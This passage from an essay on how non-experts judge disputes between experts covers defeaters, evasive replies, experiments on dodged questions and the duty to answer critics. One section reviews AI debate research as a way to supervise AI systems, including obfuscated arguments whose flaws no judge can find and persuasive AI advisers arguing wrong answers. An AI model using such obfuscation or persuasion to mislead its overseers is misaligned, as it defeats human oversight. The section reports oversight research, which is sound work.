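| Appeal to bad consequences | "If people believe you, they'll stop taking their medicine." | No, but it may be a reason for care in saying it |
| Bare denial | "It does nothing of the kind." | It gives no reason |

The distinction between rebutting and undercutting comes from the philosopher John Pollock. *Justification and Defeat* (1994) defines P as a *prima facie* reason for Q if P supports Q but other information could override that support. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between P and Q, that is, to doubt that P would be true only if Q were.

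In his example, an object looks red, which gives you a reason to believe it is red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that these can make things look red when they aren't. You should no longer infer that the object is red, but you have no reason to think it is some other colour.

The tea example is similar. If the patients joined when their symptoms were at their worst, their improvement is poor evidence that the tea works, but that timing isn't evidence that the tea fails. The placebo trial, however, is evidence against the claim that the tea works.

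### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

So a critic can refute an argument completely without showing that its conclusion is false. If the 50 patients are the only evidence, a novice who learns about the selection problem should go back to what he would have thought of the tea had the doctor never mentioned them, rather than conclude that it doesn't work.

To apply the marker, the novice therefore has to note whether the source repeated the conclusion or the argument. A doctor who still recommends the tea may have other grounds for it, but one who still cites the 50 patients, and never mentions how they came to join, has repeated the argument that the critic attacked.

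A source who repeats the conclusion but gives no argument for it is harder to judge. The novice could look for other support she has offered, preferably in her longer writings, since an interviewer may have given her only ten seconds. If the novice finds none, it seems fair to assume that the source still relies on the old argument.

### Responses that leave nothing to answer

Ridicule, bare denials, attacks on motive and appeals to consequences are dismissals if they come alone. A source who repeats a claim after people have only laughed at it hasn't ignored a refutation. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) observe in *The burden of criticism* that some critical reactions give the arguer hardly any clue about how to respond convincingly, while others convey the reasons behind the criticism. If someone tells the doctor only that the tea "does nothing of the kind", she can do little except give her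 evidence again.

In practice, people mix refutation with dismissal. A critic might ask whether the tea cures baldness too, then explain that patients joined when their symptoms were worst and would probably have improved anyway. The doctor still has to answer that explanation, despite the joke. A courteous reply of several pages may contain no relevant reason. Novices should therefore ignore the tone and look for a reason, though this is hard when the rude person is on the other side.

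Attacks on motive need more care. The chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) in the collection *Bad Arguments* describes the mistake of judging a claim solely by its origin. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a president who dismisses a senator's argument about a crisis as "politically motivated". It says that *ad hominem*, genetic fallacy and avoiding the issue are all correct labels for this. The definitions of such labels are often disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a novice doesn't have to choose between them and only needs to notice that the president hasn't answered the senator's argument.

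Still, a novice can't ignore motives altogether. A patient who has to take the doctor's word would want to know that she sells the tea. The charge gives him a reason to rely less on her word, but it doesn't change how good her argument is. Someone able to check the argument could set the motive aside. A novice usually can't check it, so he should count the motive against her honesty, as Anderson does, and not treat the charge as a refutation that she failed to answer.

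A bare denial can also be evidence if it comes from an expert. If ten headache specialists say that the tea doesn't work but give no reasons, the novice still learns that they agree, and agreement among experts is the second kind of evidence on Goldman's list. But their denial doesn't show that the doctor meets the marker for dialogic irrationality.

Demands for evidence fall somewhere in between. Govier holds that a question by itself isn't an objection. Walton thinks it depends on the question. Asking some questions is enough to make an argument default, but others do so only if the person asking can support them with evidence. "Where can I see the records?" looks like the first sort, since the doctor's argument depends on those records. "How do you know the patients weren't lying?" looks like the second, and the doctor can reasonably ask why anyone suspects that they were.

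Some evidence suggests that people without training can recognize an irrelevant reason. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, interviewed 108 students and library visitors in the Netherlands about what makes arguments strong or weak. One argument for the claim that science degrees lead to good pay was that a man who had studied veterinary medicine had a nice job. A participant objected that having a nice job doesn't show how much he earns. But these were short arguments on everyday subjects, and readers have much less to judge by in a dispute between specialists.

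### Replies to replies

A criticism can fail too, and then the original argument recovers. Pollock gives a rule for keeping track of this, which in simplified form has three parts:

1. An argument stands if nothing attacks it or anything it rests on.
2. An argument also stands if everything it rests on stands and every attack on it has fallen.
3. An argument falls if something it rests on has fallen, or if an argument that stands attacks it.

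Suppose the doctor answers that she recruited her 50 patients at routine annual check-ups, so they weren't at their worst when they joined. If nobody objects, her answer defeats the criticism about selection, and her original argument stands again. A novice who stopped reading after the criticism would wrongly conclude that her argument had been refuted.

The rule gives no verdict when two arguments attack each other. In Pollock's example, Smith says that it is raining, and Jones says that it is a fine sunny day and not to believe Smith. You consider them equally reliable and have no other evidence about the weather. Pollock thinks that you should believe neither, and he adds a category of "provisional defeat" for such arguments. It isn't reasonable to accept them, but they can still cast doubt on others. (He goes on to argue that harder cases need a further revision.)

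Novices should be careful with this rule, because applied mechanically it favours whoever spoke last. The latest argument stands because nobody has attacked it yet, and it then determines which earlier arguments stand. That is reasonable for someone who has understood each step and found no fault in the last one, but a novice may have only the last speaker's word that the argument is sound.

### What a novice can check

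Some features of an exchange can help a novice estimate whether a criticism succeeded, but each is fallible, and they sometimes conflict.

**Does the critic state the claim as its author would?** The novice can compare the author's sentence with the critic's version. If the doctor said that the tea prevents some migraines and the critic shows that it doesn't prevent all of them, the critic has refuted something she didn't say. A critic who does this repeatedly should lose some trust too. But a critic can state a view accurately and still be wrong about it. And some authors complain of misrepresentation whenever a criticism is damaging, so the novice should check the critic's version against what they originally wrote.

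Whether a criticism refutes an argument depends on which premise it attacks. If four separate studies support a conclusion, a critic who refutes one leaves the other three. But when each step in an argument depends on the one before, refuting any step is enough. The novice can try deleting the disputed passage and asking whether the author would still have an argument. However, authors seldom say which kind of argument they are making, and critics have an incentive to present the weakest premise as the one everything else depends on.

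Anyone can check the exoteric parts of a criticism, such as whether a quotation is accurate, whether a cited article contains a certain number, or whether a column of figures adds up. A novice may give these points too much weight because they are the ones he can check. A critic who finds a wrong date and two misquotations may appear to have refuted the source without addressing its main statistical argument. Repeated errors of this kind are still some evidence of how careful the source is.

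Narrowing or rewording a claim after criticism suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original claim was refuted. Suppose a doctor says in March that a tea prevents migraines, and in June, after a placebo trial, that it may help some patients. The trial probably influenced the change, but she may only have been clearing up a misunderstanding. Honest people also revise their claims more readily than stubborn ones, so a novice who treated every revision as a defeat would end up trusting the stubborn. McIntyre and McKitrick revised their benchmark after Huybers criticised it, and that counts in their favour. The doctor's revision would be more suspicious if she used the cautious wording with critics and went back to "prevents migraines" on the packet.

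When people on the claimant's own side accept a criticism, their agreement is stronger evidence than a rival's, because they would usually prefer the criticism to be wrong. For example, von Storch and Zorita accepted that the hockey-stick method was biased while arguing against its critics, McIntyre and McKitrick, so a novice could give that concession a good deal of weight.

A lack of concessions is harder to interpret. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and notes that their agreement adds little or nothing to the guru's credibility. By the same reasoning, their failure to concede a point does little to show that the point is wrong. Critics also like to cite concessions by "even her own colleagues", but the colleague may be an old rival or may have conceded something much smaller, so the novice should read the concession itself.

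**Did a prediction fail?** If the source made a prediction, this may be the most useful check, because a novice who couldn't follow the reasoning may still be able to see the result. But a prediction usually depends on other assumptions besides the claim, and one of those may be wrong instead. If the doctor predicted that migraines in her town would halve within a year and they didn't, perhaps few people drank the tea. One dry day also doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain. It helps if the source said in advance what would count as failure. An explanation for the failure that the source gives only after the result deserves less credit, although it may be true.

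### One exchange in two versions

Suppose a hydrologist says that a bottling plant is draining a lake. She argues that the lake fell 40 centimetres in the three years after the plant opened, and that it had never before fallen so far in three years. An engineer quotes her and answers that the county's published readings show that it fell 55 centimetres between 1988 and 1991, long before the plant existed. The hydrologist replies that the engineer works for the bottling company, and repeats that the lake has never fallen so far in three years. The engineer admits that he works for the company, and gives the page on which the county printed the readings.

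In this case, the checks show that the engineer refuted the hydrologist's argument. He quoted the claim accurately and attacked a premise that the argument uses, and anyone can look up the two readings and subtract them. If the leader of the campaign against the plant has also stopped saying that the fall was unprecedented, that is a concession from the hydrologist's own side, but the novice hardly needs it. The engineer's job would matter if the novice had to rely on him for the readings, but the county took them.

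The engineer has therefore refuted the premise, and the hydrologist has repeated it, responding only by attacking the engineer's motive. This is dialogic irrationality even in the strict sense of "refuted". The plant could still be harmful, because a drought might have caused the earlier fall and the plant the later one. The novice has good reason to trust the hydrologist less, and should look for better evidence about the lake.

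In another version of the exchange, the hydrologist makes the same opening claim, but the engineer answers that a thick layer of clay separates the lake from the water the plant pumps, so pumping can't lower the lake. She replies that dye she released in the lake reached the plant's wells nine days later, so the clay has gaps. The engineer says the dye got there through the cracked lining of an abandoned well.

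This time the checks settle very little. Each source describes the other's position fairly and attacks a step the other's argument needs. The novice can't tell how far dye travels through clay or what a cracked lining would do. Neither source has narrowed a claim, nobody on either side has conceded anything, and no prediction can be checked yet. Each has answered the other's objections, so the marker applies to neither.

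Pollock's rule, applied mechanically, would favour the engineer. His point about the well defeats the dye evidence. That restores the clay argument, which defeats the hydrologist's claim. But the novice has only the engineer's word that the lining is cracked, and this time the engineer's job is relevant. The novice is in much the same position as someone listening to Smith and Jones, and would do best to suspend judgment.

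Predictions might help the novice later. If the plant is due to close for two months of repairs, someone could ask both of them beforehand how the lake's level will change. The novice could then compare their answers with the county's gauge, although a wet summer would spoil the test.

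## How well non-experts judge exchanges between experts

In the lake dispute, the novice could see who had answered what. In real disputes, novices may miss a change of subject or mistake a confident manner for a good reply. Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is, and several experiments are relevant to it.

### Levy's objection

Levy thinks novices learn little by comparing how well experts argue. A smooth rebuttal shows that the speaker knows the issue and argues well, so it may help a novice rule out someone who has barely read about the subject. But a lobbyist who has spent ten years on climate policy has also read the literature and practised the answers. Levy expects "well prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He thinks it very likely that disputes about climate change persist partly because both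 sides seem to offer good replies.

Levy supports this with the idea of epistemic trespassing, which he takes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. Experts trespass when they judge a question outside their field, as when a specialist in viral evolution judges whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh their harms. We usually have reason to distrust such judgments, however clever the trespasser is. Levy argues that a novice who decides which of two experts argued better does much the same thing with even less training, and so has reason to distrust his own judgment.

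Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's and often gain knowledge by doing so. But he thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor at one of them, just as someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its fellows. Both have checked credentials. If the second person is wrong, the mistake was trusting the institute in the first place, and checking credentials more carefully won't fix it.

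The same could happen when readers judge whether a source is dialogically irrational. Readers who already trust the critic will tend to think the source evaded a serious objection, while those who trust the source will tend to think the objection was a quibble and the reply was patient.

Levy also says of experts' track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". Similarly, if one side of a famous dispute had plainly never answered the other, most people would have noticed, and the dispute would probably have faded. On this view, the disputes that still trouble novices are those in which both sides have replies. This argument is persuasive where many people have read the exchange closely, but even a famous exchange can go largely unread. Anderson herself missed the published replies in the hockey stick dispute.

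### The Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana

*Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens*, a 2022 paper in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, applies Anderson's criteria to a real dispute. In 2014 Ebola broke out in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ghana had no cases, but companies planned to test two Ebola vaccines there. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials, explained why and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that the country wasn't ready and that one of the trials would include children.

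The public heard about the dispute mainly through the press and radio. The *Ghanaian Times* complained that the regulator had authorized the trials "without so much as a word to the Ghanaian public". Some people believed a rumour that the trials were meant to spread Ebola. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum and never took place.

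Ghanaians could not have used Anderson's ranking of expertise to decide whom to believe, because both bodies included people who knew about clinical trials. Both also issued their statements as institutions, so nobody could easily look up the scientists behind a statement. Overseeing trials was the regulator's job, which counts slightly in its favour but does not show that it did the job well. Little of the relevant information was online, and most Ghanaians turn first to local radio or television. Many people in the rural areas where such trials often take place lack the high school education that Anderson's method assumes.

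This is good evidence that Anderson was too optimistic about what people can look up. It is weaker evidence about dialogic irrationality, because the paper doesn't identify an objection that either body left unanswered. To apply the marker, a Ghanaian would have had to take a particular objection, such as the one about children, and look for the regulator's reply. The regulator might not have mentioned children in its general reasons for approving the trials. A newspaper reader would probably have found two opposing statements and no exchange between them, and Anderson's rule is not to use the marker in that case.

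The paper proposes that experts do more of the work by publishing their qualifications, their track record and the state of expert agreement. It acknowledges that dishonest experts could exploit this, and proposes that science journalists check what the experts publish. For someone applying the marker, a list of the main objections with a reply to each would be more useful than any of these.

### What Anderson can reply

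Levy's objection is strongest against Goldman's dialectical superiority, which requires novices to compare how well experts perform in debate. By Anderson's marker, a nervous scientist who mumbles a relevant answer is not dialogically irrational. Neither is a polished lobbyist who gives a relevant answer, but the marker gives novices no reason to trust the lobbyist more for doing so.

This is a good reply, but it means the marker gives no protection against the people Levy worries about most, professionals who always have an answer ready. It does identify people who are careless or stubborn, or whose followers never hear from the critics.

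The marker also works only if novices can see whether a reply addresses the objection, and experiments can test that.

### Recognizing a refusal to answer

Frans van Eemeren and two Amsterdam colleagues, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels, ran experiments for years to test whether ordinary people share the norms behind the pragma-dialectical rules. Schellens and colleagues count more than 20 of these experiments. Participants read very short conversations and rated a remark for reasonableness, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). They almost always gave lower ratings to remarks that broke a rule. A typical experiment had about 50 participants, mostly young students, according to *Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?*.

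The experiment closest to Anderson's marker appears in *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002). Seventy Dutch high school students rated the last remark in each of 32 dialogues. In 12 of these, someone who had stated a view refused to defend it. For example, Eric wants to raise the speed limit to 150 kilometres an hour and Peter wants to keep it at 120. When Eric asks why, Peter tells him to explain why it should be 150.

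The students rated these refusals as unreasonable, though less so when the person was defending the status quo or a common belief. In four other dialogues, someone accused of something, such as cheating on a partner, told the accuser to prove it. The students found this about as reasonable as the ordinary sound replies in the experiment. So teenagers with no training in argumentation could tell an evasion from a fair refusal, which gives Anderson some support.

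But Peter refuses openly, which public figures seldom do. In *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015) examined whether people still object to an improper move, in this case a threat, when the speaker disguises it. In one dialogue, an employee who wants a promotion hints that he knows about his boss's creative tax returns. In another, a stage manager "advises" an actress to wear a costume she hates, because it would be a nuisance to look for another lead.

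The 93 secondary school students who rated these dialogues gave the open threats an average of 2.81. They gave the disguised threats 4.39, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and sound arguments between 5 and 6. When 128 older students rated a new set of dialogues, they gave open threats an average of 2.74 and disguised ones 3.76. The researchers had earlier found a similar effect for disguised personal attacks. Threats differ from evasions, but people would probably be just as unsure about a non-answer that looks like an answer.

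The younger students also gave an average rating of 4.33 to remarks that attacked the other person's circumstances or motives. People are stricter when the discussion is scientific, but many novices may still accept "you work for the bottling company" as an adequate reply to the engineer in the lake dispute.

These experiments have limits. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, most left the question blank, so it's unclear what standard they applied. The dialogues were also far simpler than real disputes. *Why Study The Overlap* notes that people judged a bad argument more leniently when they agreed with its conclusion, which is roughly what Levy would predict.

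### Noticing a change of subject

Politicians often avoid a question by answering a different one. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested how often listeners notice. In their first study, 333 people watched four minutes of a mock political debate. One speaker gave every viewer the same answer about universal health care, but some viewers saw the moderator ask him about health care and others saw the moderator ask about illegal drug use. Afterwards, the viewers tried to identify the question he had been asked from a list of four.

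Of those who heard him answer the right question, 85% picked correctly. Of those who heard him dodge the question about drugs, only 45% did, and most of the others thought that the moderator had asked about health care. The result depended heavily on what viewers were paying attention to:

| Instruction to viewers who saw the dodge | Remembered the real question |
|---|---|
| Notice whether you like the speakers | 25% |
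| No particular instruction | 39% |
| Notice whether the speakers answer the questions | 69% |

Even among people told to look for dodges, about three in ten could not recall the question.

A second study, with 243 people, added a cruder dodge, in which the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker talked about health care. Of the people who saw this dodge, 70% remembered the question, compared with 54% when the question was about drugs. The cruder dodge also made people trust and like the speaker less, while the subtler one did not significantly lower his ratings.

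The third study supports Levy most directly. In one version, the speaker answered the right question but stumbled, with pauses and "um"s. The 275 viewers rated him 2.78 out of 6 on a scale combining trust, liking, honesty and capability. When he fluently answered the wrong question, he got 3.24. A hesitant scientist could likewise be rated below a fluent evader, at least by an audience that judges people by their manner.

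In the fourth study, Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered. Among viewers who watched the speaker dodge the question, the share who could recall it rose from 39% to 88%. This is a large effect for such a small change, but some of the 88% may not have noticed the dodge. The researchers measured memory of the question, and a caption would help people remember it even if they never compared it with the answer.

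The topics were also familiar, and dodging is probably easier on technical subjects. Most adults know that drug policy and health care are different subjects, even if they lose track of the question. In a technical dispute, they may not know that the subject has changed. Suppose a critic of the hockey stick had asked about the benchmark for statistical significance, and a defender had replied at length about how to average tree-ring data. Because the question and the reply are both about statistics and tree rings, many readers would take the reply as an answer.

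### Do audiences reward engagement?

Listeners who fail to notice a dodge may still prefer speakers who engage with their opponents. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) looked for this preference in 108 public debates held in the United States between 2006 and 2015. In each debate, two small teams of experts argued over a motion, and the audience voted before and after. The winner was the team whose share of the vote rose more.

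The researchers tracked words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice. In a debate over whether millennials "don't stand a chance", for example, one team said that young people had an advantage with social media as "digital natives". The other team, which won the debate, answered that Generation X had founded the companies that made them digital natives, and that it was known as the digital generation too.

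Across the debates, winning teams took up more of their opponents' words than losing teams did, usually to disagree. When annotators read a sample of 50 such words in context, the team repeating the word was challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in seven. A statistical model that used these patterns predicted the winner correctly 63% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. How much each team spoke did not help predict the result.

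So audiences seem to slightly favour people who engage with the other side. But the votes measure persuasion, and a team could address every point its opponents made and still be wrong. The method is also crude, because it can't separate a responsive reply from one that merely borrows the opponent's vocabulary. In 13 of the 50 cases, the annotators decided that the word wasn't a genuine shared point, often because the two teams were using it for different ideas.

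### Picking the right side after a debate

To test whether a debate leads novices to the truth, researchers need questions with known answers. Many experiments of this kind come from work on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI. They hoped it would be harder to keep up a lie than to expose one. The judge is in much the same position as a novice listening to two experts.

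Early results were mixed, according to a review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see, and found that judges did better after a debate than after consulting a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges when the judges couldn't see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

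The finding about persuasiveness bears on Levy's view that persuasive skill is a threat to novices. But he imagines a trained debater facing an expert without that training, whereas the debaters in these experiments were evenly matched, and skill may do most harm when only one side has it.

Two more recent experiments recorded people's beliefs both before and after the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of an AI model argued opposite sides with citations, and the participant could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random.

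Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. The participants chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate and chose again.

| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
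|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. But after a debate, participants were still wrong about three times in ten on COVID-19 and more than four times in ten on the unfamiliar topics. Guessing would be wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but their own statistical test does not support this.

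In these debates, each side had several chances to answer the other, so a novice could rarely, if ever, apply Anderson's marker and would have to judge by the arguments. The experiments suggest that doing so is only slightly better than nothing.

The results for single advisers are more alarming. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the participant began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. In about half of these sessions, the participant gave up the right answer. Advisers who were right did better, even without an opponent, winning over about three quarters of the participants who had started out wrong. But a novice who hears only one fluent expert is taking a large risk, which is a good reason to look up the critics even when a source seems convincing.

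The participants also overestimated how often they were right, especially those who reported more than 80% confidence, although debate reduced the problem.

Novices may judge better in groups. In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups of people reached a verdict by weighted voting, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Asking an AI model to judge is less dependable. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Both models were much more accurate than the human participants at the start, and newer models may respond differently.

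### Flaws that nobody can find

Each turn in Carro and colleagues' debates had no more than 100 words. Real experts may argue over hundreds of pages, and a long argument can contain a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who were working on AI debate, called this an obfuscated argument.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. She splits the other possible divisors into a million blocks and states, for each block, that no number in it divides hers. If all million statements are true, her number is prime.

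Bob has run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal a divisor, and finding one for a number that size could take longer than anyone can wait. So Bob knows that at least one of Alice's statements is false, but not which. Alice doesn't know either, so Bob can't expose her by clever questioning.

A novice watching them would probably side with Alice. She has made a million specific statements, and Bob can only say that something is wrong somewhere, which sounds like a bare denial. If he challenges one block, her statement about it is almost certainly true, and he looks worse. He can offer his test as separate evidence against her conclusion, but the novice can't check the test.

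Less artificial arguments can have the same problem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A critic could accept that each step of an argument is very probably correct and still reasonably doubt the argument as a whole. Its author could truthfully say that nobody has found a mistake in it.

This can make Anderson's marker pick out the wrong person. Bob keeps saying that the number isn't prime without identifying an error in Alice's argument, so a novice who applies the marker strictly might call him dialogically irrational. It would be fairer to count general reasons for doubt, such as Bob's test result or evidence that similar arguments have failed before, as responsive replies. But that makes it easier for a lazy critic to dismiss a long, sound argument.

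Researchers have proposed debate formats meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments, but the formats are designed for AI systems, and public disputes don't follow them. It's hard to say how often real disputes contain such arguments, since by definition nobody can point to the flaw. A novice should be wary of treating the failure to find an error in a very long argument as strong evidence that the argument is right.

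### What helps a novice

The experiments suggest that novices can usually recognize an open refusal to answer and often notice a crude change of subject. They are much worse at noticing when someone fluently answers a similar question instead of the one asked. When both sides keep answering, novices pick the right side only somewhat more often than chance.

The simplest way to check whether an answer fits the question is to read the exchange instead of watching it. Before their first study, Rogers and Norton gave 48 other people the text of the speaker's answer and asked which question it fitted, and 94% correctly chose health care. A reader can also go back to the question, which a listener usually can't do.

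Writing the objection down as a full sentence and keeping it next to the reply helps a novice judge whether the reply answers it. Rogers and Norton warn that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which may make dodging easier. If a novice summarizes the criticism of the migraine study as "problems with the study", a reply about the number of patients seems to answer it. If he writes "patients joined when their symptoms were worst, so most would have improved anyway", he can see that the number of patients doesn't address the objection.

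Sources often restate an objection before replying to it, so the novice should compare the restatement with the critic's own words, just as he compares a critic's version of a claim with the source's.

More time should also help, though the evidence is indirect. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment spent about 11 minutes on each claim, and someone with a free weekend could follow up the citations. But more time alone won't enable a novice to tell whether two technical terms refer to the same problem. He could ask someone trained in the field whether the reply is about the same thing as the objection. This is a much easier question than who is right, and people who disagree about the dispute may well agree on the answer.

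None of this removes people's leniency towards their own side. A novice can test for it by asking whether he would accept the same reply from someone he distrusts.

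## When a source may leave a critic unanswered

Sometimes a novice searches everything a source has published since an objection appeared and finds no reply. The source may be evading the objection, but a well-known source can't answer every critic, and some critics don't deserve an answer. Before counting silence against a source, the novice needs some idea of which objections a responsible person has to answer.

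### Who owes an answer, and why

The philosopher of science Helen Longino places the duty on scientific communities. People can't see all their own biases, so she thinks that a community produces knowledge only if its members respond to criticism and revise their views where necessary. Miller writes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that dissenters break this norm if they hold on to their view without giving a relevant response to criticism. That is close to Anderson's marker, but Longino's norm also applies to the majority. Elliott quotes her in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* as saying that dissenting voices "must be cultivated".

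The logician Ralph Johnson thinks anyone who argues has a duty to answer critics. As Govier (1997) explains in *Arguing Forever?*, he holds that an argument needs a "dialectical tier" as well as its premises and conclusion. In this tier, the arguer answers well-known objections and deals with rival positions. Johnson thinks people argue to persuade others rationally, and a listener who knows of a good objection has a reason to remain unpersuaded until someone answers it. Govier's example is the case against Canada selling a nuclear reactor to China. Some people support the sale because China would otherwise burn more coal, so a campaigner against it has to address coal to complete the argument.

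Govier cites some evidence that people need to be pushed to consider objections. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about what causes unemployment, failure at school and reoffending after prison. Half couldn't state an objection to their own view. People who have to answer objections must at least find out what those objections are.

Scott Aikin defends Johnson's requirement using the idea of defeat, as in Pollock's rule. On this view, a source who leaves a defeating objection unanswered has failed to give her audience a reason to believe her, even if she is polite.

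### Govier's regress

A reply to an objection is itself an argument. If every argument needs a second tier, the reply needs one too, and so does the reply to any objection against the reply. If each answer draws two new objections, one objection leads to two, then four, and the tenth round alone brings 512. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), Johnson quotes Govier's description of this regress as "a staircase that mounts forever".

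Govier finds it unsatisfactory to stop the regress by judging replies only on their premises and conclusions, because a reply with good premises can still face a serious objection, which was the reason for having a second tier. Hard work can't end the regress either, since a person who has answered every objection by November 30 may meet a new one on December 1.

So Govier distinguishes two standards. To make an Exhaustive Case, an arguer needs a cogent main argument and must deal with every objection and rival position raised so far, by rebutting it or amending her own view. To make a Good Case, she needs to do this only for the significant ones. An objection is significant if it is logically serious, meaning that it would refute the position or ruin the argument if it were correct, and if the audience takes it seriously. Govier thinks an arguer should answer even a silly objection if her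 audience seems to find it important.

She offers this only as a rough guide, and its two parts can conflict. Only six specialists may have heard of a devastating technical objection, while millions have heard a bad one. Govier gives weight to the audience partly because arguers are biased judges of which objections are serious. That's sensible advice for persuading people, but the marker concerns whether a source considers the evidence against their own view. A novice has more reason to worry when an expert ignores an objection that would defeat her argument than when she ignores a popular, silly one, which may just mean she is a poor communicator.

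### What the critic has to bring

Kristina Rolin's remedy is to require critics to support their challenges too. Rolin (2017), in *Scientific Community*, says that a scientist who makes a claim must either give enough evidence to satisfy her main audience or accept a "defence commitment", a duty to defend or revise the claim whenever someone challenges it with counter-evidence or another kind of argument. The claim stands until someone makes such a challenge. Rolin quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who compares this to the presumption of innocence in court, which holds until the court hears evidence to the contrary.

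Without such a burden, a critic could ask "How do you know?" about every premise and then about every answer, and drive the source up Govier's staircase with almost no effort. Under Rolin's rule, the critic needs a reason for each challenge. This shortens the staircase but doesn't guarantee that it ends, since a well-informed critic may have plenty of reasons.

It also leaves open who decides whether a critic has met the burden. In practice the source decides first, and she can always tell herself that no critic has. The novice shouldn't rely on her verdict and can judge for himself whether the criticism called for a reply.

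Rolin also thinks that scientists may give priority to objections from their own specialty, since no scientist could satisfy the standards of every possible audience. She compares this to an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Everyone on a beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if they all dived in, more people might drown, so it works better to give the duty to a lifeguard. The others keep a secondary duty to act if the lifeguard doesn't.

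On its own, this arrangement would let a small circle of like-minded researchers ignore everyone else, but Rolin accepts it only as long as it serves the aims of science. Some archaeologists, for example, have used traditional flood stories as evidence about past events. Folklorists have found that such stories share elements that appear almost everywhere, so nobody can tie those elements to a particular time and place. Because these archaeologists rely on the folklorists' subject, they can hardly dismiss a folklorist's objection as coming from an outsider.

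Rolin uses the case mainly to argue that the folklorists have a duty to speak up, even though correcting another field does little for their own research or careers. When a source points out that nobody in a neighbouring field has objected, novices should consider that perhaps nobody there had a reason to spend the time.

### Cost, standing and earlier answers

Probably the most common excuse for silence is that refuting a claim takes longer than making it. Someone can say in one sentence that a vaccine causes an illness. To answer properly, a researcher has to find data on people who did and didn't have the vaccine, check that the two groups were otherwise similar, and explain all this to people who have never read a medical study. If a critic posts 20 such claims a day, answering them could take up the researcher's whole career.

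A source with limited time can reasonably ignore most weak objections when she receives many of them. But limited time is a poor reason to ignore one serious objection for years, because a source with time to repeat her claim in ten interviews usually has time to write a page about the main argument against it. If she hears the same objection constantly, writing a reply is an even better use of her time, because one reply would answer hundreds of people.

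Another excuse is that a reply would lend standing to a critic who doesn't deserve it. If a leading biologist debates someone who rejects evolution, the audience may conclude that the two are roughly equal authorities. Jeremy Fantl (2024) makes a related argument about universities in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He holds that you shouldn't invite a speaker to campus if you know that what the speaker says is false and demeaning. He adds that anyone who defends the invitation can't consistently grant that they know this.

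However, a paleontologist can refuse to appear on stage with the denialist and still answer his objection by publishing a page about the whale fossils that doesn't name him. So the worry about giving a critic standing is usually a reason to choose a suitable place for the reply. It justifies complete silence mainly when hardly anyone has heard the objection and answering would spread it.

A source may also say that someone has already answered the point. Rolin's lifeguard example supports this excuse, because one good answer from a colleague can spare everyone else the work. But the earlier answer has to address this particular objection, and the excuse fails if critics have since found fault with that answer. A source who says "we dealt with this in 2009" is then relying on an answer that is itself in dispute, so the source's secondary duty applies again.

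Pointing to an earlier answer takes about a minute, so lack of time doesn't excuse a source who fails to do it. Saying "People have debunked this many times" isn't enough, because the novice still has to find the debunking and has only the source's word that it exists.

### Can anyone pick out bad faith?

Many sources justify their silence by saying that a critic isn't sincere, and sometimes they are right. Elliott cites an internal tobacco industry memo with the line "doubt is our product". Patient replies may not discourage a company with that aim, since it wants the debate to continue.

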